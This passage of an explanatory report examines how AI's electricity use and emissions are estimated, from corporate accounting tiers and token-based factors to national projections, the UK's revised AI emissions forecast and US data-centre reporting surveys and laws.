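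Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, sets out a four-tier method, first published in June. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, the framework that the climate software company Watershed published in August, has three tiers. Both let a company use a different tier for each AI service, depending on the data available. Llopis-Garcia scores the quality of the usage data and of the emissions factor from 1 (best) to 5.

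| Llopis-Garcia's tier | Watershed's tier | Data the company needs | Quality: usage data / factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Provider | Supplier's emissions figure for the customer's own use | 1–2 / 1–2 |
| 2a | Activity | Fresh input, cached input and output tokens for each model; region | 2 / 3 |
| 2b | None | Messages or active users for each product | 4 / 3 |
| 1 | Spend | Annual spending | 5 / 5 |

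Tier 3 is empty for now because no major AI provider offers customers independently checked emissions figures for the models or services they use. Watershed illustrates its Provider Tier with Google's figure for a median prompt, but that figure describes Google's users as a whole, not any one customer.

#### Exact token counts

For Tier 2a, Llopis-Garcia converts billed tokens into "effective tokens", which allow for differences in energy use. A fresh input token counts as 0.30 of an output token and a cached one as 0.05. For the worked session:

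*(0.05 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 5) ÷ 1.339 = 0.34 million effective tokens*

Dividing by 1.339 avoids counting some input twice, because the benchmark measurements behind the method already include the energy used to read a question. A company that knew only the total of 5.55 million tokens would have to assume an average mix with no caching, and would get 1.68 million effective tokens, five times too many for this session.

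Even when token counts are exact, the energy used per token is uncertain. Llopis-Garcia uses ML.ENERGY's measurements of open models and assigns each closed model to one of three classes, by size if the developer discloses it and otherwise by its place in the developer's price range. Claude Sonnet, for example, falls in the middle class, which has an emissions factor of 0.039 kg CO2e per million billed tokens on an average world grid. Running the model less efficiently would raise that factor 2.8-fold.

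Watershed's factors are much higher. Its hypothetical company uses 17.6 billion tokens a year at prices close to Claude Sonnet's, and the detailed version of the Activity Tier puts the emissions from those tokens at 5.4 tonnes. Llopis-Garcia's middle-class factor would give about 0.7 tonnes for the same tokens. Most of the difference comes from electricity, though Watershed's larger allowance for training explains part of it.

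Watershed derives its energy factors from Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt and an assumed prompt length of 500 tokens, a length Google has never confirmed. It also appears to count data-centre overhead twice, since Google's figure already includes it and Watershed multiplies by PUE again. This adds 45% to the electricity estimate in the worked example, which uses a PUE of 1.45. Llopis-Garcia's factors may be too low if real services are less efficient than the benchmark.

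#### Messages, users and spending

Many office assistants don't report tokens, so Tier 2b estimates them from the number of messages. If a company doesn't have message counts either, Llopis-Garcia assumes 30 messages a month for each active user. The universities' figures of 34 and 49 messages a week suggest that this assumption could be several times too low for some organisations, although those figures count only people who were active that week.

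Reasoning adds another uncertainty. By default, the method assumes that 5% of conversations use a reasoning mode and that the model writes 25 times as much in those conversations. The 5% figure is based on Claude users in early 2025, before reasoning became the default in many products. For a 200-person firm in one of Llopis-Garcia's examples, raising the share to 24% increases annual emissions from 8.5 to 12.9 kg.

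Sometimes a company doesn't know which model it is using. Microsoft's reports on its 365 Copilot assistant give the number of prompts and active days but don't name the model, so Llopis-Garcia assigns Copilot to the most energy-intensive class.

Spending is the poorest guide to an organisation's total. Llopis-Garcia found that spend-based estimates were 1.7 to 12.3 times as high as estimates from physical data. Spend-based estimates use an average for a whole industry, which includes web hosting and other services with different prices and energy needs. The estimates also depend on price. If Watershed's imaginary company negotiated a 30% discount, its spend-based emissions would fall from 13.4 to 9.4 tonnes without any change in electricity use. Moving to a cleaner grid at the same price would not change the estimate, although emissions from running a model vary ninefold between regions.

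In Watershed's example, each step to better data lowers the estimate, though better data won't always do so. The estimate based only on the total number of tokens is 9.1 tonnes, below the spend-based figure and above the one from the detailed Activity Tier.

A company should first collect better data on the services that account for most of its AI use. Llopis-Garcia estimates that fifty developers' use of coding agents emits 2.1 tonnes a year with a mid-range model and 8.3 tonnes with a leading one. The lower figure is about 250 times the emissions from all the AI messages sent by the 200-person firm. Miscounting those messages by a factor of several would therefore affect the total much less than the choice of model for the developers.

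### Decisions the figures can support

The evidence is good enough to justify choosing models by task. Tests on open models show large differences in energy use, and Llopis-Garcia's classes differ by a factor of 12. Hausfather sends searches and mechanical work to smaller models for this reason. An organisation should record success rates as well as tokens, since repeated attempts can cancel the saving.

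Logging tokens by model and by kind (fresh input, cached input and output) also makes sense, starting with the heaviest users of agents. When better energy factors appear, the organisation can use these records to recalculate earlier years. Llopis-Garcia reports that Anthropic's usage-based enterprise plan provides these counts for each user and model, while its seat-based plan reports only usage credits. A buyer that wants to account for its energy use therefore has a reason to prefer the usage-based plan.

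Whether to shorten an agent's conversation history is harder to decide, because the saving depends on how much energy cached input uses relative to fresh input. Using Couch's factors, halving the cached input in the worked session would save 20% of the energy. The saving would be 3% if cached input used 1% as much energy as fresh input, and 31% if it used 25% as much.

Buyers can ask for the missing data when they negotiate contracts. Watershed prioritises the model's name, its energy per 1,000 tokens, the region that serves the customer, and emissions by both the location-based and market-based methods. Garland and Heneghan would add the number of model calls that each type of request triggers and the mean energy per call. Neither list includes a separate figure for the energy of cached input, although for a coding agent it may be the most useful number a provider could disclose. A single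 customer may not get these data, but a university system or a large company has more bargaining power.

The region where a model runs matters when a company reports carbon as well as electricity. Emissions per kWh vary more than fivefold across the United States, according to Watershed. Customers who use a model through a cloud company can sometimes choose the region, but users of a chat assistant usually can't.

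The figures can't show which of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini is the most efficient. Estimates for closed models often rely on prices, so a price cut could look like a gain in efficiency. Llopis-Garcia's method is useful for accounts, but it can't rank closed models within a class because it gives them all the same energy per token.

An organisation or grid operator also cannot use annual totals to work out how much power AI will need at the busiest hour. Garland and Heneghan warn against using their results to estimate peak demand, because their model does not include when requests arrive or how many agents run at once.

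## National and global estimates, and why projections have missed

Grid planners need national totals, but most governments count data centres' electricity together with that of other commercial buildings, so researchers have to estimate national and global use. In *Data Centre Energy Use*, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) reviewed more than 100 publications and found 2030 projections ranging from just over 200 TWh to nearly 8,000 TWh. Even for 2020, the published figures differed by a factor of six.

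### Three ways to estimate a sector

A bottom-up estimate starts from the equipment. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country has 3 million accelerators of 1 kW each, which run at 60% of full power on average in buildings with a PUE of 1.2:

*3 million × 1 kW × 0.60 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours = 19 TWh a year*

If the average load is 80% and the PUE is 1.3, the same chips use 27 TWh, or 44% more. Analysts can buy chip sales figures, but they usually have to assume the load.

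Top-down estimates start from electricity that utilities or companies have measured. Ireland's statistics office, for example, adds up the grid operator's meter readings. Its totals were 1.2 TWh for 2015 and 3.0 TWh for 2020, as cited by Mytton and Ashtine in *Sources of data center energy estimates*. Where no such statistics exist, researchers can use company reports. Kamiya and Coroamă collected data on 60 large operators, whose data centres used about 200 TWh in 2023. They assumed that these operators made up 70 to 90% of the market for cloud and rented data centres, which put that market's total use at 220 to 285 TWh. Adding 71 TWh for companies' own server rooms and 10 to 20 TWh for other sites brought the world total to 300 to 380 TWh.

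That result agrees with two others in the same review. The best global studies average 335 TWh for 2023, and the best country estimates add up to about 360 TWh. But the 71 TWh for server rooms is a 2018 figure that Kamiya and Coroamă assumed had not changed. Company totals also don't show how much of the electricity went to AI.

Extrapolation extends a past total using a growth rate or a proxy such as internet traffic. It takes little time or money, but the result depends on which past period the analyst uses. According to Kamiya and Coroamă's figures, data-centre electricity use grew by about 0.7% a year between 2010 and 2018, and by 8 to 13% a year between 2018 and 2023. At 0.7% a year, it would rise from 340 TWh in 2023 to 357 TWh in 2030, while at 13% it would reach 800 TWh.

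Projections for distant years may have to rely on past trends, since nobody can list the equipment that will be running in 2050. In *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, Fan, Wilson and colleagues base their lower bound on 2010 to 2017, when efficiency gains held consumption down, and their upper bound on 2020 to 2024, when demand grew faster than efficiency. Their range for 2050 is 1,800 to 5,000 TWh. They also warn that projections made during a boom can carry its hype forward.

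### Berkeley's estimates for the United States

The US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes the most detailed bottom-up estimates for any country. Its December 2024 report estimated that US data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023, according to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* (Kamiya and Coroamă give the figure as 178). The same report projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. The laboratory's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%.

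Smith and colleagues begin with annual shipments of AI accelerators, which the market research firm IDC expects to rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. They assign these chips to servers and, assuming that each server runs for five years, calculate how many are in service at any time. They estimate the average power of each type of server, add storage and network equipment, and multiply by PUE.

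The average power comes from a formula that treats a server as either busy or idle:

*average power = busy power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)*

Utilisation here means the average share of a server's computing capability in use over a year. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for training but only 20% for inference by 2030, because operators need enough machines for the busiest hours. The 2024 report assumed 40% for inference.

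Take a hypothetical inference server with a maximum power of 10 kW, which draws 7 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle. At 20% utilisation, it averages 3.0 kW, and more than half of that is idle power. If utilisation were 30% and idle power 3 kW, the average would be 4.2 kW. Of the assumptions that Smith and colleagues varied, these two made the most difference:

| Assumption changed | US data centres in 2030 |
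|---|---|
| None (reference case) | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs | 664 TWh |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Inference servers busier, with higher idle power | 782 TWh |
| All low values together | 521 TWh |
| All high values together | 843 TWh |

The update also lowered the figures for past years. Smith and colleagues put growth from 2023 to 2024 at 14%, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023, somewhat below the laboratory's earlier figure. IDC had reduced its count of chips shipped in those years, and the new assumptions about inference lowered the estimated power of each server.

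The reference case for 2028, 464 TWh, falls in the middle of the old range, but it reflects several large changes that work in opposite directions. Recent forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 are up to 50% lower than earlier ones. But each new chip draws more power, and the update counts custom AI chips, which the 2024 report left out.

The range of 521 to 843 TWh may still be too narrow. Some industry experts told the laboratory that idle servers in commercial AI data centres could draw 50% of their maximum power, although a chip architect supported the original figure of 20%. At 50%, the hypothetical server would average 5.4 kW instead of 3.0 kW, but the highest scenario assumes only 30%. The estimates could also be too high, because Smith and colleagues assume that every custom AI chip goes to a US data centre. They assume this because nobody publishes the number abroad, but Google rents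 out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

### The IEA's estimates for the world

The International Energy Agency (IEA) applies this kind of bottom-up model to the whole world. Its April 2026 report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030. Consumption grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection from the year before. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. These data centres would then account for about two thirds of the sector's growth over that period.

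The IEA kept its central projection close to the previous year's, despite a boom in investment. According to its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, shortages of chips, gas turbines and transformers and delays in grid connections are limiting how fast companies can build. The agency thinks these bottlenecks make very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but sees room for higher demand afterwards.

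The IEA and Berkeley separate AI from other computing in different ways. The IEA does so by site. It describes "AI factories" as data centres built specifically for AI and tracks their construction by satellite. Counting by site leaves out AI chips in ordinary data centres and includes any other work done at the AI sites. Berkeley counts AI servers wherever they are, but lists their cooling separately.

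Berkeley projects that AI servers will use about 357 TWh in 2030 before cooling, or 55% of US data-centre electricity. That is more than three quarters of what the IEA expects AI-focused sites to use worldwide. Much AI computing may take place outside AI-focused sites, but Berkeley and the IEA also differ on total data-centre use. The IEA's 2025 report projected about 430 TWh for all US data centres in 2030, a third less than Berkeley's 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues describe the two methods as broadly consistent and attribute the gap to different forecasts of chip and server shipments.

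### How projections went wrong

The figure of nearly 8,000 TWh comes from a 2015 paper by Andrae and Edler, who worked at Huawei. They multiplied expected data traffic by the energy used per unit of traffic. Traffic is a poor proxy because a data centre's energy use depends mostly on how much its servers compute, and a short message can require more computing than a long film. They also assumed that efficiency would improve by no more than 5% a year from 2022. Mytton and Ashtine found no explanation for that limit, and its sources were magazine articles.

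Andrae later reduced the middle projection for 2030 from 2,967 to 974 TWh. The lower figure is close to the IEA's 950 TWh, but it came from assumptions about internet traffic rather than forecasts of AI servers, so the match is probably a coincidence.

The old figures stayed in circulation after Andrae revised them. The Shift Project, a French think tank, based a 2019 study of video streaming on the 2015 model. It also confused bits with bytes, which added a further eightfold error. Newspapers in Europe and North America repeated its claim that an hour of streaming emits 3.2 kg of CO2, a figure that Kamiya and Coroamă consider about a hundred times too high.

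Steady growth rates caused another large overestimate. In 2018, Belkhir and Elmeligi took an estimate for 2008 and raised it by 12% a year:

*704 TWh in 2017 × 1.12¹³ = 3,070 TWh in 2030*

The formula's projections were already too high when the paper came out. A detailed bottom-up study by Masanet and colleagues later estimated that data centres used 205 TWh in 2018. The formula assumed that consumption would keep growing by 12% a year, which did not account for the energy saved as companies moved their computing from inefficient server rooms to large cloud data centres.

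Many estimates also rely on old or untraceable inputs. Mytton and Ashtine traced 258 estimates from 46 publications, published between 2007 and 2021, to 676 sources. Of these, 22% dated from 2010 or earlier, 11% had broken web links and 10% were cited too vaguely to find. Fewer than a third of the sources were peer reviewed.

Estimates that look independent often share a source. IDC's sales data appear in 43% of the publications. In one chain Mytton and Ashtine followed, a 2018 paper cites a 2016 paper that cites a 2014 paper, and all three also use IDC data. An error in those data would affect all three without making them disagree. Berkeley's update still depends on IDC, although the laboratory compared several IDC releases and a rival firm's figures to see how much they varied.

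Some errors arise when one author misreads another. De Vries calculated that the AI servers built in 2027 could use 85 to 134 TWh a year, not counting servers from earlier years. In a 2024 report, the IEA projected 90 TWh for AI in 2026, probably because it took de Vries's figures for one year's new servers as totals for all AI servers. Kamiya and Coroamă estimate that, under de Vries's assumptions, all AI servers together would use between 236 and 365 TWh in 2027.

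Requests for grid connections are an unreliable guide to demand because companies may ask several grid operators to connect the same project, and many projects never go ahead. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, counted about 140 proposed data centres that would need 50 GW, more than the country's average electricity demand of 37 GW. Only 71, needing 20 GW, had firm financial commitments. Mytton therefore describes an announced data centre as "a claim on power", and treats projections from project lists mainly as evidence of where developers want the grid to grow.

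Smith and colleagues estimate that even finished US data centres use about half of their connection capacity on average, because they need spare equipment and room for maintenance. The 649 TWh projected for 2030 is an average draw of 74 GW, which at that rate would require 148 GW of connections. Treating those connections as constant demand would give about 1,300 TWh. The full connection still matters to a local grid operator, who must be able to supply the peak.

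Some projections have also been too low. Masanet and colleagues expected data centres to use 210 TWh in 2023 if trends continued, which is 30 to 45% below Kamiya and Coroamă's later estimate. They had good equipment data but did not foresee that growth would speed up. By 2025, data centres were using more than twice as much electricity as the lowest projections for 2030.

Kamiya and Coroamă may have been too cautious themselves. In March 2025, they checked high projections for AI's electricity use by estimating the cost of the chips. An extra 100 TWh a year requires an average of 11.4 GW, or 11.4 million chips of 1 kW each. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost about $340 billion. Kamiya and Coroamă considered worldwide spending of about $1 trillion by 2030 plausible, enough for about 300 TWh, and projected that AI would use 200 to 400 TWh in 2030.

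The arithmetic was sound, but investment has grown much faster than they assumed. The IEA reports that five technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. The two-year total would be over $1.1 trillion, although some of that also pays for buildings and other equipment. The agency's figure of 465 TWh for AI-focused sites is now above their range.

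### The UK's hundredfold revision

In July 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published an estimate that AI computing would cause 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes of CO2 emissions in 2035, less than 0.05% of the country's projected emissions.

Gabbatiss (2026), in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher than thought*, an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief, tested the higher figure against the department's own forecast of 11.2 GW of AI data centres. With an average load of 90%, they would use about 88 TWh a year:

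*0.142 million tonnes ÷ 88 TWh = 1.6 grams per kWh*

The government's target for the whole grid in 2030 is 50 grams per kWh, about thirty times as much. Gabbatiss calculated that the data centres would emit about 2 million tonnes a year if gas power stations supplied 5% of the electricity. DSIT declined to explain its analysis and then deleted the figures.

DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) replaced the original figures in April with a range of 34 to 123 million tonnes, or 0.9 to 3.4% of the UK's projected emissions. But the new figures are totals for the ten years from 2025 to 2035, while the original ones were for a single year.

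Press reports on the UK's forecasts of AI emissions mixed ten-year totals with single-year figures. Bambridge (2026), in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*, compared 123 million tonnes over the decade with 0.142 million in 2035. City AM's *Britain’s data centres are eating the grid* did the same with the lower figures and also described the change as a hundredfold increase. An AI-written summary, OECD's *UK Government Underestimates AI Data Center Carbon Emissions by Over 100-Fold* (2026), presented both figures as ten-year totals.

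Dividing the new totals by ten gives a fairer comparison:

| Million tonnes of CO2 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate for 2035 | 0.025 | 0.142 |
| Revised total, 2025–2035 | 34 | 123 |
| Revised average per year | 3.4 | 12.3 |
| Revised total ÷ original | 1,360 | 866 |
| Revised yearly average ÷ original | 136 | 87 |

The reported hundredfold increase is therefore about right for an average year, but the figures the newspapers printed beside it differ by a factor of about a thousand.

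The factor could be smaller for 2035 itself, because DSIT expects emissions to be falling by then as the grid becomes cleaner. At exactly 50 grams per kWh, generating the 88 TWh would emit 4.4 million tonnes, 31 times the original high figure. DSIT's high scenario combines the fastest growth in AI with a grid that misses the country's 2050 climate target, so much of the revised range reflects uncertainty about power stations rather than AI.

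DSIT wrote that it had updated the figures "to reflect new analysis", without identifying a mistake. Its published method is now clearer. The department takes the number of AI chips from a model by the consultancy McKinsey, converts that to electricity use and multiplies the result by the grid's emissions per unit of electricity under each scenario. It also includes emissions from making hardware and building data centres. Readers still depend on McKinsey for the demand figures, and its projection of US data-centre capacity in 2030 more than doubled in the 20 months to September 2024.

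The revised document's estimate of water use also looks wrong. It says AI computing in the UK will consume 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. Spread over 88 TWh, the upper figure is about 5,700 litres per kWh, some 5,000 times what Google's data centres consume per kWh. If DSIT meant litres instead of cubic metres, the upper figure would be 5.7 litres per kWh, which is believable if it includes water used to generate electricity.

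### From one answer to the whole sector

Bahi's conversion from daily energy to average power also connects per-task figures with national totals. For N requests a day at E watt-hours each, the average power P in watts is:

*P = N × E ÷ 24*

At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per answer, a billion answers a day would draw an average of about 14 megawatts. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025, an average of nearly 18 gigawatts. The billion answers would account for less than a thousandth of that, or less than 1% if each answer used ten times as much energy.

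The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. The small figure per answer and the large figure for the sector can both be correct, because most of the sector's electricity goes to other uses.

Heavier tasks fill part of the gap. The table applies the formula to energy figures from earlier sections, with invented numbers of uses:

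| Daily use (invented) | Energy per use | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion short answers | 0.34 Wh | 14 MW |
| 1 billion reasoning answers | 4.7 Wh | 196 MW |
| 100 million short videos | 124 Wh | 517 MW |
| 10 million working days with coding agents | 1,300 Wh | 542 MW |

Ten million people using coding agents as Couch did would draw almost forty times as much power as a billion short answers. All four uses together would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, or only 7% of the average load of AI-focused sites. The video figure is especially uncertain. With Bahi's full range of 4.3 to 944 Wh per clip, the same 100 million videos could draw from 18 megawatts to 3.9 gigawatts.

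Training is probably a much larger part. Smith and colleagues assume, based on data from the research firm Omdia, that training used about 35% of the power drawn by US AI servers in 2024 and will use 20% in 2030. If the 2024 share applied to AI-focused sites worldwide, training would draw about 6 gigawatts.

Idle capacity may account for just as much, but the evidence conflicts. Berkeley's assumptions imply that an inference server can use more than half its electricity while idle. Google attributed only about 10% of the energy of its median prompt to idle machines. Google may run its machines unusually well, but the definitions also differ. Google's measurement counts a server working at a fraction of its capacity as active, while Berkeley's formula treats the unused fraction as idle time.

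AI is also used for much besides chatbots. Google researchers estimated that before 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, machine learning took 10 to 15% of the company's energy, or 2 to 3 TWh in 2021. Agents also add ordinary computing, because they search databases and run programs between calls to the model. Mytton therefore argues that forecasters can't rely on GPU counts alone.

Nobody can yet divide the sector's electricity among these uses. The IEA notes that no comprehensive statistics exist on how often people use AI or how demanding their requests are. Smith and colleagues found no verifiable data on how busy inference servers are, and the split between training and inference comes from a market analyst's estimate. Companies do not publish how many model calls their agents make.

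Without such data, it is also hard to predict future totals from the fall in energy per task. According to the IEA, the energy used for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If that applied to all AI work, a 50% rise in the electricity use of AI-focused sites would mean they did fifteen times as much work in 2025 as the year before. The number of people using the main AI services only tripled, so each user would have accounted for about five times as much work. The calculation is crude because it ignores training, but it shows how heavier use can cancel a very large gain in efficiency.

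### What makes a projection more reliable

Comparing old projections with later estimates is a simple test that few publications apply to their own work:

| Projection | For | Projected | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrae and Edler, 2015 | World, 2020 | 345–1,200 TWh | 200–380 TWh |
| Belkhir and Elmeligi, 2018 | World, 2020 | 990 TWh | 200–380 TWh |
| Masanet and colleagues, 2020 | World, 2023 | 210 TWh | 300–380 TWh |

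The bottom-up study came closest, although it did not predict the change in trend. Kamiya and Coroamă also found that a study's method was a good indicator of its quality. The global studies they rated as low quality were all extrapolations, and their estimates for 2023 averaged 1,013 TWh, three times the average of the high-rated ones. Peer review was less informative, since five of the nine peer-reviewed global estimates got one of the two lowest ratings. The ratings are the two reviewers' judgements, and Kamiya co-wrote one of the European studies rated high, but the later estimates in the table support their low opinion of extrapolation.

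Publishing the inputs lets others find mistakes. Gabbatiss could test the British estimate because DSIT had published the capacity figure it was based on, even though the department would not release the rest of its analysis. Berkeley publishes its assumptions about lifetimes, utilisation and idle power, so a reader who disagrees with one can see roughly how much it matters, but the shipment data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole calculation.

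Scenarios are most useful when each changes one assumption. Berkeley's 2024 report gave only a low total, which set every uncertain assumption low, and a high total, which set them all high. The update's separate cases show that assumptions about inference servers can add 133 TWh to the 2030 figure, while 15% fewer chips would remove 71 TWh. Kamiya and Coroamă advise against projecting more than five years ahead. Fan and colleagues project to 2050 because climate policy needs figures that far ahead, but they present a wide range of possible paths, not a prediction.

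Measured data would narrow the range most. Researchers can already check a bottom-up model's total for Ireland against meter readings. To improve projections for AI, they would also need data on how much power inference servers draw when idle and how busy the servers are through the day. A planned US federal survey and the EU's facility reports could supply some of the missing measurements, but a site's yearly total would not separate the energy used by busy servers from that used by idle ones.

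## The United States: a federal survey of data centres and bills to require reporting

The United States has no official count of the electricity its data centres use. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, asks utilities each year how much power they sell, but its form groups data centres with other commercial and industrial customers. Officials have relied on Berkeley's modelled estimates instead. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* (2026) described a growing view in Washington that these estimates were insufficient. In November 2026, the EIA proposed surveying data centres directly.

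### The pilot surveys

On 25 March 2026, the EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies (EIA, 2026). It sent web questionnaires to operators in Texas and Washington state and interviewed others in person in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centres in these places and asked each to report on at least one site.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted a compulsory survey. In a March letter published by the Office of Senator Warren, they argued that the lack of reliable, standardised data put grid planning at risk. In its reply to Warren on 9 April, EIA (2026) explained that the pilots had to be voluntary because they ran under a general clearance for testing questionnaires. Tristan Abbey, the agency's administrator, called the pilots "a necessary step" towards a mandatory national survey.

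In the pilots, EIA asked about annual electricity use, the type, age and floor area of the data centre, PUE, servers and cooling. It also asked about behind-the-meter generation, the power a site produces for itself, which utilities' sales figures don't include. EIA gave each site only some of the questions, depending on its location, and a company with twenty data centres could report on just one. The answers therefore can't be added up to a total, even for Texas. EIA ran the pilots to find out which questions operators can answer well.

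EIA planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both by 30 September. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results from the pilots by late November.

EIA had reason to be careful about procedure. In early 2024 it used an emergency clearance to start a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose machines also use a lot of power. A mining company and a trade association sued in Texas under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal questionnaires. EIA abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received.

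### Form EIA-872

The new proposal follows the ordinary procedure. On 27 November, EIA published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, proposing an annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, or Form EIA-872. The public has 60 days to comment, until 26 January 2027. The form then needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

The survey would cover every data centre whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least 1 MW. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a facility can be a whole building or a clearly separate part of one, and it includes the cooling and backup power. Campuses whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report.

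The cost of filling in the form is not a serious objection to the survey. According to Voltgrid News's description of the notice, EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and spend a total of 12,200 hours on the form, or about 8.7 hours each. At the notice's rate of $94.94 an hour, the total cost is $1.16 million, or about $830 per respondent. By comparison, if 1,400 sites used all of the 192 TWh that Berkeley estimated for 2024, the average site would use 137 million kWh a year and spend about $11 million on electricity at 8 cents per kWh.

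EIA would run the survey in 2027 and ask about the previous year. It is moving its other consumption surveys to a yearly cycle too. In May, EIA (2026) proposed an annual version of its survey of manufacturers, which it had run every four years. Yearly collection matters more for data centres than for most industries because their consumption changes so fast that a survey every four years could miss most of a boom.

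The notice does not say whether operators would have to respond, although Abbey's April letter referred to a mandatory survey. It says the survey will cover "energy consumption and energy-related physical and operational characteristics" but does not list the questions, so it is not yet clear whether any will be about AI.

A voluntary survey could badly underestimate electricity use even with a high response rate, because a few sites use much of the electricity. Suppose the 1,400 sites use 250 TWh in all, and the 50 largest use half of that, at 2.5 TWh each. If the operators of ten of those 50 sites refuse to answer, the response rate is still above 99%, but the survey misses 25 TWh, a tenth of the total. EIA could estimate the missing sites' use, but that would bring back the modelling that the survey is meant to replace.

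### What the survey can and cannot measure

A complete count would directly test the national estimates. In a model like Berkeley's, errors in the assumed inputs can cancel out. Measurements of total energy use and PUE would show whether the model's figures for each are right, but finding out why a total was wrong would also take data on servers.

The survey and the model would first need to cover the same facilities. Berkeley's estimates include small server rooms, while Form EIA-872 would leave out anything below 1 MW. Ten thousand server rooms drawing an average of 100 kW each would use 8.8 TWh a year, nearly 5% of Berkeley's figure for 2024. Cryptocurrency mining could cause a larger mismatch. Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) notes that Berkeley's estimate for 2023 excludes it, so a survey that counted mining sites would give a higher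 total even if the model were perfectly accurate.

If the form asks for each site's highest demand as well as its yearly energy use, it could also help planners judge requests for grid connections. Berkeley's estimate that finished data centres use about half their connection capacity is an average. Actual figures for 1,400 sites would show how much that share varies and whether AI sites differ from the rest.

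To separate AI from other computing, EIA would have to ask about servers or workloads. For example, a hypothetical site that uses 300 million kWh a year and has a PUE of 1.2 uses 250 million kWh for computing equipment. If the operator reports that servers with accelerators use 60% of this, AI accounts for about 150 million kWh, or 180 million with its share of cooling and other overhead. Without the operator's figure, AI's use could be anywhere from zero to 300 million kWh.

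Many operators couldn't say how much of their electricity goes to AI. A colocation company rents out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. It can read the meters, but it may not know whether a tenant's machines train a language model or process insurance claims. EIA would have to question the tenants as well, or accept a rougher classification by type of site. Even a count of accelerators would include some used for scientific computing or rendering films.

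None of these designs would let readers calculate the energy used by one AI answer from the survey alone. They would also need the share of the site's energy that went to a particular service and the number of requests that service handled. Most companies treat the number of requests as a trade secret, and EIA gives no indication in the notice that it will ask for it.

Some advocates of reporting have blurred this distinction. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to make data centres report their electricity use to EIA in detail. As an example of the harm done by missing data, it cites estimates for a single query that range from 0.24 to 3 Wh. But the higher figure came mostly from a wrong guess about the length of ChatGPT's answers, which no facility report would have corrected. The paper argues more convincingly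 that grid operators who don't know how much power data centres will use have to plan cautiously, and that other customers pay for the unused capacity.

### Reporting by utilities

Congress has also created a second source of data through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a law about permits for energy and other projects. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 in November. EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports that President Trump signed it on 3 December. Most of the attention went to its rules on who pays for new power lines, but it also covers reporting. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, cites a fact sheet in which Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the law's sponsors, says that utilities would have to report separately the electricity they sell to data centres. 商傳媒 adds that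 EIA must change Form 861, its yearly questionnaire for utilities, to collect these figures.

Utilities already meter these customers for billing, so the figures should be reliable and cheap to collect. Their gap is different from the survey's: they omit electricity that data centres generate themselves. If a campus uses 500 million kWh and generates 200 million of that with its own gas turbines, its utility will report only 300 million. The difference could grow as developers who can't get a grid connection build their own power stations. The law also covers cryptocurrency mining, so the new line on the form may combine mining with AI and ordinary cloud computing.

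The two forms could be used to check each other. The electricity that operators report buying for a group of sites should match what utilities report selling to those sites. A large discrepancy would show that one form is missing sites or that the two define a data centre differently.

A third set of records covers only the largest customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity markets, approved a proposal requiring utilities to register customers of 50 MW or more, according to 商傳媒. The report links the rule to PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Department of Energy, in a filing to FERC about PJM, argued that tracking whether projects open, shrink or fail can help assign the cost of new power stations to the right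 customers. Such tracking could also reduce the double counting that makes lists of proposed data centres a poor guide to future demand. An annual survey of consumption can't track projects that never open, because they use no electricity.

### Bills that would go further

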